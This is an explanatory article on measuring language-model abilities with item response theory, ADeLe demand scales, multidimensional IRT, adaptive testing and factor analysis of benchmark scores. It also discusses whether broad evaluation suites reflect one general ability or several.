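Supporters of ability profiles use a broad pool of questions, like the one in HELM. They work out which abilities each question requires and use the model's answers to estimate how much of each ability it has, rather than averaging the results. This method needs only the model's answers, unlike a test that looks inside the model.

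Averages can hide large differences even within one benchmark. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements in *MATH*, a set of competition problems, but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry. Someone who wants help with surveying would care about the second figure. However, this model may be particularly weak at trigonometry, or the trigonometry problems may simply be harder. To tell which, evaluators have to estimate the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the model.

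### Item response theory

Educational testers have a standard way of doing this, called item response theory (IRT). In a common version, the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This is the curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for whole benchmarks, applied to single items, so a test taker whose ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty (b) again has a 50% chance of success. The third number, a, corresponds to the index's slope. Testers call it the item's discrimination, because it determines how sharply the item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones.

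A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and an 88% chance on a second item with a = 2 and b = 0. A weaker model, with θ = −1, has chances of 27% and 12%. The gap between the two models is 46 points on the first item and 76 points on the second, so evaluators learn more from the second item about which model is better.

Software estimates these numbers together from a table of which models answered which items correctly. Two models that each get 80 of the same 100 questions right can get different ability estimates, because a right answer on a highly discriminating item counts for more. The method can also flag faulty items. Strong models may do worse than weak ones on a question with a wrong answer key, like the one about 14 bags of cookies, which gives the item a negative discrimination.

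Researchers have used IRT on language-processing systems since 2016, according to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), and a 2021 study found that accounting for questions' difficulty and discrimination made leaderboards more reliable.

### Several abilities in one question

With a single θ, IRT still gives each model only one number. The multidimensional version gives it several, and gives each item a weight for each ability. For two abilities, the formula becomes

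P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d reflects the item's overall difficulty. Suppose the abilities are reading and arithmetic. One model has the profile (2, 0), so it reads well and calculates poorly, and another has the profile (1, 1). The table gives their chances on three kinds of item, all with d = 1.

| Kind of item | Weights | Profile (2, 0) | Profile (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
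| Word problem | 1 and 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Reading only | 1 and 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Arithmetic only | 0 and 1 | 27% | 50% |

Word problems that depend equally on both abilities can't distinguish these two models, however many problems the test includes. Evaluators need questions with different demands, which is one reason to start from a broad pool.

The formula also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. This seems doubtful for word problems, since a model that reads perfectly but can't add will still get the answer wrong. *Cognitive diagnosis*, a related family of methods from education, includes a stricter rule. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a table marks the abilities each item requires, and a model is expected to succeed only if it has mastered all of them. If a model fails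 a word problem, the additive formula somewhat lowers its estimates for both reading and arithmetic, while the stricter rule implies that it probably lacks at least one of them.

### ADeLe, step by step

IRT estimates depend on which other models took the test. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids this dependence by rating the questions first. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described it in a March 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The figures here come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

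The researchers began by writing 18 scales for what an item can demand.

| Group | Scales | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 11 | Attention, comprehension, expression, abstraction, logic, quantities, space, understanding other minds, and three kinds of critical thinking and self-monitoring |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday life |
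| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the item is, and how long it would take a competent person |

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+". A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Length has its own scale because test makers often make an item harder by combining several easy tasks. A model that gets single sums right 95% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although ten sums demand no more quantitative ability than one. A separate number shows how hard the answer is to guess, for example 75 for a question with four options.

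Next, five people rated a sample of items, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good. They then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus, averaging 0.86, so the researchers had it rate the remaining items. This produced 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

They then ran 15 models on all the items and plotted a characteristic curve for each model and scale. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the about 3,800 items on which no other demand was higher than the one for natural science. They plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. Llama-3.1-405B's curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, so its ability on this scale is 4.3. A model's 18 abilities form its profile.

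The number of hard questions in a test affects this ability much less than it affects an average. Llama answered 62% of these items correctly. If the researchers had added 500 copies of every level-5 item, Llama's average would have fallen below 40%, but the curve and the ability would have stayed the same. Adding new models to the comparison would not change the ability either.

The estimates have weaknesses. The natural-science set can keep items that demand as much logic as scientific knowledge, so a low score there may partly reflect poor logic. The researchers also fixed the far end of each curve by adding an artificial point with no success at level 20, which counts for half the total weight. This probably matters most for the strongest models, because some of their estimated abilities are above 5, where the battery has very few items to check them against.

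The profiles still show some sensible patterns. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic and quantities. More surprisingly, they also did better on understanding other minds, though only about 300 items test that ability.

### Predicting right and wrong answers with ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. In practice, they got better predictions by training a small statistical program for each model to estimate the probability of success from an item's 18 ratings and its guessability.

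They compared this program with two others. One used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was an eight-billion-parameter language model that they trained to predict success from the question's text. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, and use the same measure as Huang and colleagues' experiment, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

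| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings had no advantage over the trained language model in predicting results on familiar tasks, but once GPT-4o had produced them, training took four seconds for each model instead of 300 hours. They did better on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs a prediction. They were also better calibrated, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained model.

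Even so, 0.75 is well below 0.84, and the scores fell most for the strongest models. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a lack of items hard enough to reveal where strong models fail. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the problem would be worse for the models of late 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

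These results support the demand ratings more than the profiles. The program learned from the ratings and each model's answers, not from the 18 ability estimates. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted about as well as all 18, so accurate prediction can't show that all 18 describe real and separate abilities.

### What benchmarks mix together

Researchers can infer abilities from models' answers instead of choosing them in advance. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, does this by applying multidimensional IRT to results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 did not give the program these labels. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 matched to general reasoning and safety by looking at which benchmarks went with each.

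The table gives the correlation between each benchmark's scores and the two dimensions. Ai2's safety dimension has lower values for safer models, so a large negative number in the last column means the benchmark tracks safety closely.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
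| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on stereotypes. To answer one of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid assumptions about age. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading or reasoning more than bias. WMDP asks about dangerous topics and counts a missing or refused answer as the safe result, so models that reason better tend to get worse safety scores.

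A single average score also hides differences between groups of questions in some benchmarks. *HarmBench* mostly tracks safety, but its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, are much less related to safety. *WildJailbreak* includes 250 harmless requests among its 2,250 items to catch models that refuse too often, and these requests have more to do with reasoning than with safety.

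The correlations do not prove which abilities a question requires. Ai2 estimated the dimensions from the same answers that make up the benchmark scores, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap. And if developers of stronger models also worked harder to remove bias, BBQ scores would rise with reasoning scores even if the questions needed little reasoning. Researchers could check by rewording the BBQ questions to be easier to follow and seeing whether the weaker models improve.

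The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Safety could look like one ability in Ai2's analysis and several in AISI's without either being wrong, because the two used different tests and models.

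ADeLe's ratings, which don't use any model's scores, point to similar mixing of abilities. One popular suite uses China's civil service examination to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that the exam's questions also demand a good deal of most other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate models well. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team scored 14 benchmarks on how well the abilities they measure match the ones they claim to measure. The highest score was 40%, and nine benchmarks got zero. These low scores may reflect strict scoring as much as flaws in the benchmarks, but they are a good reason to read a benchmark's questions before trusting its label.

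### A detailed profile for mathematics

A developer who wants to improve a model needs categories more specific than "reasoning". In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities. Some are kinds of knowledge, such as algebra, and others are kinds of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model marked which abilities each question requires. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked 10% of the markings. The researchers then estimated ability profiles for 41 models from the models' answers on three mathematics benchmarks.

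The profiles were fairly consistent across benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 had a rank correlation above 0.5 between the models' estimated abilities on every pair of benchmarks. This is encouraging but somewhat hard to interpret, because a model that is good at mathematics in general will tend to score well on everything. The evidence would be stronger if estimates of algebra ability on one benchmark predicted algebra ability on another better than they predicted geometry ability there.

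Zhang and colleagues also predicted answers to new items, using only the markings. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the average scores were above 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for items from a different one. Ordinary IRT and a model's overall accuracy both scored 0.50 because the researchers gave every new item the same default difficulty, so these two methods assigned a given model the same chance of success on every item and could not rank the items. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule, such as assuming that items with more markings are harder.

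The profile is least reliable for abilities that few questions require. Where fewer than ten questions required an ability, the estimate often had little relation to the model's accuracy on those questions. A chart with 35 bars makes every estimate look equally precise, so evaluators should put an uncertainty interval on each bar or leave out those based on few questions.

### Choosing the next question

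IRT can also make testing much cheaper. If a model has already solved ten hard problems, an easy one will teach the evaluator very little. The usual measure of what an item will teach is its Fisher information, which for a single ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question is most informative about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For a question with discrimination a = 1, the information is 0.25 at that point but only about 0.05 when the model has a 95% chance of success. In adaptive testing, the evaluator asks the question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

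Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) extended this to several abilities in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. Their formula has one general ability that affects every item and three others that matter more for some items than others. At each step, the method picks the item that should most improve its predictions for the target tasks.

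After 16 items, the method predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks that the model had not taken, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error fell below 6 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because each actual score came from 128 items and so has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. Some items also take far more tokens than others. A question about errors in a table can take 60 times as many as one about world religions. Taking these differences into account reduced the number of tokens that models had to read and write to reach an error of 7 points by 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000.

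These tasks were new only to the model being tested. The researchers had already run 55 other models on all of them and used the results to estimate what each item demands. The method therefore can't predict scores on a task that no model has been run on, whereas ADeLe attempts to. Its average error of 7 points is also too large to settle a choice between two models that differ by 5. The main analysis left out models that reason at length, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. The method seems most useful for a first look at a new model, before spending money on full tests of the tasks that matter.

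Narrower purposes may require even fewer items. AISI found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several individual safety benchmarks. Ai2 found that the most informative 10% of its questions gave nearly the same picture of the models as the full set. Ai2 also warns that someone could use the same information to remove the best safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

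### How many models the estimates need

AI evaluators usually have few models and many questions, whereas exam boards have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. Having so few test takers makes the item estimates unreliable. If only 41 models have answered a question, a few lucky guesses can change its apparent difficulty and discrimination a lot. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The traditional estimation methods sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* cites their warning that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and their advice to simulate answers from the fitted model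 and see whether the software recovers the parameters used to generate them.

More data would help, but many developers publish only total scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs the results for each item. ADeLe avoids the shortage of models by estimating each profile from one model's answers, but it relies on GPT-4o's ratings instead.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen held-out items. A buyer who only wants to know which model is best on a benchmark can keep using the average score.

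### Two ways to find weak spots

EvalTree uses a language model to write a short description of the skill that each item tests, then sorts similar descriptions into groups and subgroups to form a tree. It then identifies branches where the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If the tested model does badly at algebra only because of abstract algebra, EvalTree should report abstract algebra as the weakness, rather than algebra as a whole.

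Zeng and colleagues found that EvalTree identified weak areas more precisely than two earlier methods. Training a model on problems aimed at those weaknesses raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems did. However, EvalTree applies the same threshold to every branch, so its results don't show whether a model is weak at a skill or the items are hard for every model. It also runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due to chance.

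*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from inside a model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate concepts, which another program labels. The researchers record how strongly each concept is active on each item, then look for concepts that are associated with wrong answers or that a set of benchmarks barely covers. Across ten benchmarks, 314 concepts were missing entirely, including some about law and the AI's own role, while English football was among the best covered.

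The football result is also a reason for caution, since a concept can be active because the text mentions it, even if the question requires no knowledge of it. A model may therefore score low on items about Manchester United for reasons unrelated to football.

### Who decides what the abilities are

All of these methods require a decision about what counts as an ability. Zhou and colleagues took most of their scales from earlier research on human and animal minds. Zhang and colleagues used a language model and experts to define abilities. Ai2's dimensions came from the data, but people chose the names once they saw which benchmarks the dimensions matched. Another group could divide the same questions differently and report a different weakness. Kim and colleagues' ablation scores have the same problem, since a language model wrote the questions that defined each ability.

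People agree on the ratings, and the ratings predict new answers. Both facts are good evidence that the scales capture something about the questions. But the ADeLe Team itself says that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" as long as evaluators check how well they predict. If so, several sets of labels may work about equally well, and it is safer to use a profile to predict a model's answers than to read it as a list of the abilities the model really has. A developer who reads "weak at abstraction" should try training on abstraction and see whether the items predicted to improve do so before accepting the diagnosis.

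### Abilities that no question demands

If none of the questions requires a certain ability, the answers contain no information about it. ADeLe v1.0 has few items that demand much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, and it has no scale for some parts of navigation. BenchMIRT could not have identified an ability to plan a long project, for example, unless some of its benchmarks tested it. Bohacek and colleagues' method is limited to the concepts in its autoencoder's dictionary.

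An ability can also be invisible because all the models have it. The ADeLe Team uses this to argue against IRT and factor analysis, which rely on differences between models. If every model in a set can read English, reading will not appear as a separate dimension, although a model that couldn't read would fail nearly everything. Scales fixed in advance avoid that problem. They also let an evaluator see some gaps before running a model, such as a benchmark having no items above level 2 on a given scale. They don't help with an ability that nobody has written a scale for.

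### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

A profile can predict a model's answers well without showing how the model produces them. Suppose every item in HANS, a test of sentence reasoning, were rated 2 for logical reasoning. BERT got about 55% of them right, so its curve would cross 50% slightly above level 2, and its profile would suggest that it can do this kind of reasoning about half the time. The profile would hide the more important fact that BERT was nearly always right when simple word-matching rules gave the right answer and usually wrong when they didn't.

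ADeLe's scale for unusual items is a partial remedy, since a model that relies on memorized examples should do worse as items become less familiar. But GPT-4o rates how unusual an item is from the question alone, without information about what a particular model saw in training. Evaluators could also add a scale for whether word-matching gives the wrong answer, which would greatly improve the predictions for BERT, but they would first have to suspect the shortcut, as McCoy and colleagues did when they designed HANS.

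## Whether broad suites measure one ability or many

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, while ADeLe gives it 18. Which is more useful depends on how scores vary across models. If one underlying ability accounts for nearly all the differences, most benchmarks will rank the models in nearly the same order. A buyer would learn little from a twentieth benchmark, and a developer who reported "reasoning" and "coding" scores would have no grounds for treating them as separate abilities. But if models differ in several abilities that aren't correlated, a single index leaves out information such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's particular strength at repairing software.

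Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. Factor analysis grew out of this work.

### How factor analysis works

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the way scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. A general factor contributes to the scores on every benchmark in a set. With one factor, the formula is

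benchmark score = loading × factor + remainder

Researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model has its own value of a shared factor, and each benchmark has its own loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The remainder of each score reflects everything else, including luck and any skill that only that benchmark requires.

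If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of algebra, geometry and history have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The middle column of the table shows the resulting correlations. The last column shows other made-up results, in which the two maths tests correlate with each other but not with history.

| Pair of tests | One dominant factor | Separate maths ability |
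|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Algebra and history | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Geometry and history | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, a model's history score predicts its algebra score almost as well as its geometry score does. Someone who claims that models have a distinct mathematical ability needs results more like those in the last column. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes this point about real maths benchmarks.

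Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for. For the three loadings above, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that some researchers use instead, would give about 76% for the same correlations, because it does not separate variation the tests share from variation specific to each. Other researchers report the first factor's share of the shared variation only, which is 100% whenever they extract a single factor. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

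Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Extra factors always reproduce the correlations more closely, even if they only fit noise. A common safeguard is parallel analysis, which generates random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks and keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in the random data. Other rules can give very different answers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that, on one set of 12 benchmarks, parallel analysis kept one factor, while a criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalizes complexity selected four.

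### The general factor in model scores

Researchers who analyse language models' scores across many tasks nearly always find that the scores rise and fall together. Kearns describes an early example from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues analysed HELM results for 29 models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they settled on three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted poorly by the usual standards. The factors also overlapped, and the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

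Ilić and Gignac had far more data in 2024. They started with a leaderboard of 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. They tried to fit the scores to a theory of human intelligence with separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but the fit was not acceptable. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with knowledge.

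Newer models show much the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They took this as a sign that current benchmarks are largely redundant, and built NeuroCognition, three narrow tests adapted from clinical psychology, to measure more basic abilities. The model must complete a grid of patterns in one test, sort cards by a rule that changes without warning in another, and search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the ones it has ruled out in the third.

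There is little evidence that the NeuroCognition tests measure something new. Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the battery as a whole mostly reproduces the general ranking. The picture version of its pattern test looks more distinctive. Its correlation was only 0.09 with the general average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of visual patterns. However, the 0.87 comes from six models, and its 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.99. The 0.09 comes from all ten models, but its interval is still about −0.57 to 0.68, so the pattern test could be fairly closely related to general ability.

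### Taking out size and release date

A general factor easily appears in language models' scores because larger models are better than smaller ones at almost everything, and newer models are better than older ones. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age. To see how much of the general factor comes from size, researchers can predict each score from the model's size and then correlate the prediction errors across tests.

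Kearns did this for 4,395 models with downloadable weights on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes spotting sarcasm, judging causes and tracking shuffled objects. The correction lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the correction and six after it, so even the uncorrected scores did not reduce to a single ability. Correlations between individual tasks varied widely. Two tasks about looking up facts in short lists correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11.

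Kearns concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's results is best explained as a stand-in for model size. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial and size explained a little under half of the variation in Kearns's own largest factor. Kearns also reports that this factor's share of the shared variation fell from 72% to 41% after he added model size to the formula and transformed the scores to allow for an S-shaped relation between ability and score. However, the share was already 41% with the transformation alone.

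The factor may reflect a real general ability even if it tracks model size, because size may be one of the things that make a model more able in general. But the correlations that remain after correcting for size don't prove that such an ability exists. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text, and the one with more or better text will tend to do better on many tasks at once.

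For the newest models, correcting for release date is more practical than correcting for size, because developers often do not publish model sizes. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores, and still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark. In this small sample, then, most of the general pattern remains after correcting for release date.

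The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialized as some developers began training them to reason at length. But the last group is too small for parallel analysis, which kept only one factor in every group large enough to test. By then, leading models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, and correlations tend to fall when scores hardly differ.

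Krakauer also looks for specialization by subtracting the general component from the scores on the five main benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The subtraction itself probably produces most of this pattern. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high one has to be offset by low ones. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

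### Zhu's four hypotheses

Zhu ran the most direct test of whether some benchmarks in a broad suite measure a separate ability. Zhu used data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Removing entries with too few scores left 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A model listed at several reasoning settings counts as several configurations.

Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench covers customer service with software tools. The other eight test academic knowledge, scientific coding, reading long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

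According to the file records, Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds about an hour before copying the leaderboard, but the public copy of the plan came later. The second hypothesis has two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of the shared variation | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. The dominant factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
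| 2b. Removing the date trend shrinks its share | A drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. The economic benchmarks form their own factor once the date trend is gone | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load most strongly, at 0.40 or more | It keeps only one factor for all 12 benchmarks | No |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the reduction in error is above zero, and most of the four benchmarks agree | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055); three of four agree | Yes, with linear methods |

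The miss on 2b means very little. The interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data fit both no effect and a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, as originally planned, the drop was 24.1 points and would have passed. Zhu also based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing model size. Zhu later corrected the mistake but didn't change the threshold.

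Hypothesis 3 failed more clearly. In parallel analysis, the first factor explained 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variation, above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data. The second explained 0.91, well below its cut-off of 1.57. Removing the date trend still left one factor. Zhu extracted three factors anyway, as an exploratory step, and all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers loaded at 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic ability" would be a doubtful name for it.

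To test hypothesis 4, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, once using their plain average and once using three factors estimated from them. In each round, Zhu estimated the factors and fitted both predictions on four-fifths of the configurations, then tested them on the rest. The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced squared error by 0.037, which is small next to the total variation of 1 but is about a sixth of the error that the average left.

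These figures came from ridge regression, a linear method that predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. With decision-tree methods, which sort configurations into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, raising the error by 0.18 to 0.23. Tree methods usually need more data than 96 cases, and here they were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used only the average. That is a reason to give the linear result more weight. However, the plan did not specify a method, and the finding changes direction depending on which one is used, so it needs to be repeated on new data.

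The result also does not show that economic work requires a separate ability. Using three factors improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average. The 11 benchmarks that Zhu used to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1 also included Terminal-Bench Hard, an older set of command-line tasks, so some of the gain may come from including a benchmark similar to the hidden one. Zhu did not try hiding all the economic benchmarks and Terminal-Bench Hard at once, which would be a fairer test.

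Hypotheses 3 and 4 can have different results without contradiction because parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it is larger than chance would produce in a sample of 96, while much smaller patterns can improve a prediction. Predictions of an economic score from the average alone were typically off by nearly half a standard deviation. That is accurate enough for a buyer to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two leading models with similar averages.

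### Evidence from individual questions

Benchmark totals can hide differences that appear in the answers to individual questions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks and compared several accounts of how the answers are related. An account with only one general factor scored 0.90 at predicting held-out answers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding a factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predicted answers about as well, but that account implies that scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, which is plainly false.

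The general factor and the benchmark-specific factors also correlated with different features of the models. The general factor rose reliably with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, hardly changed with size but was much higher in instruction-tuned models. Those models tended to be lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. If every score reflected a single ability, instruction tuning should not be associated with a gain on one benchmark and a loss on another. This pattern is better evidence for several abilities than a count of factors is, but the comparison is between existing models, and the tuned ones may differ from the rest in other ways.

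Benchmark names are still a poor guide to what those abilities are. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible accounts continued to fit the correlations well. Some questions from different benchmarks are evidently correlated, perhaps because they share an answer format.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for features such as who had submitted each model. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. It seems that a single score can be used to identify a group of leading models but not to reliably choose the best one.

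### Why correlated scores don't reveal a shared mechanism

Correlations between test scores across models can't establish that a general factor is a general-purpose reasoning mechanism inside each model. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 20%, 50% and 80% on arithmetic and 30%, 55% and 85% on translation. The correlation is above 0.99. The same scores could arise even if arithmetic and translation used entirely separate parts of the network in all three models, because larger models have more room for both.

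Krakauer draws the same distinction for human intelligence, between *g* as a statistical summary of test scores and *g* as a real capacity that causes them. One of the oldest alternatives to a real *g* is Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that each test draws on many small, independent skills, some of which other tests also use. If there are 100 equally important skills and each test uses 60 at random, two tests will share about 36. Their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no general ability exists. This theory may fit language models well, since most of them learn from much the same internet text.

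The opposite mistake is also possible, because a mechanism that every model shares, like one for reading English, would not appear as a factor. To find out whether two abilities share a mechanism, researchers have to change something within a model. They could train it on algebra and see whether it gets better at geometry, or run a well-controlled ablation.

### A theory of how abilities relate

Factor analysis also can't name the factors it finds. Burnell and colleagues' "comprehension" factor covered tests of factual knowledge, common sense and deduction. Freiesleben argues that before writing any questions, evaluators need a theory of the ability that sets out its nomological network, meaning its expected relations to narrower tasks and to other abilities. They should then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine these into a score for each ability, and test whether the correlations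 across many models match the theory. If they don't, either a benchmark or the theory may be wrong.

Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general ability at the top. Such a theory allows for both a strong general factor and several distinct abilities, much as Hardy and colleagues found. Researchers would then have to show that a reasoning benchmark's scores relate to other reasoning tests more closely than general ability alone would explain.

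Kearns objects to applying whole theories from human psychology to language models, because people don't have parameter counts that predict their test scores. Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to fit the human categories supports the objection. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need changing for language models. But he replies that people who read that a model is good at "reasoning" will understand the word in its human sense, so testing should begin with the human theory.

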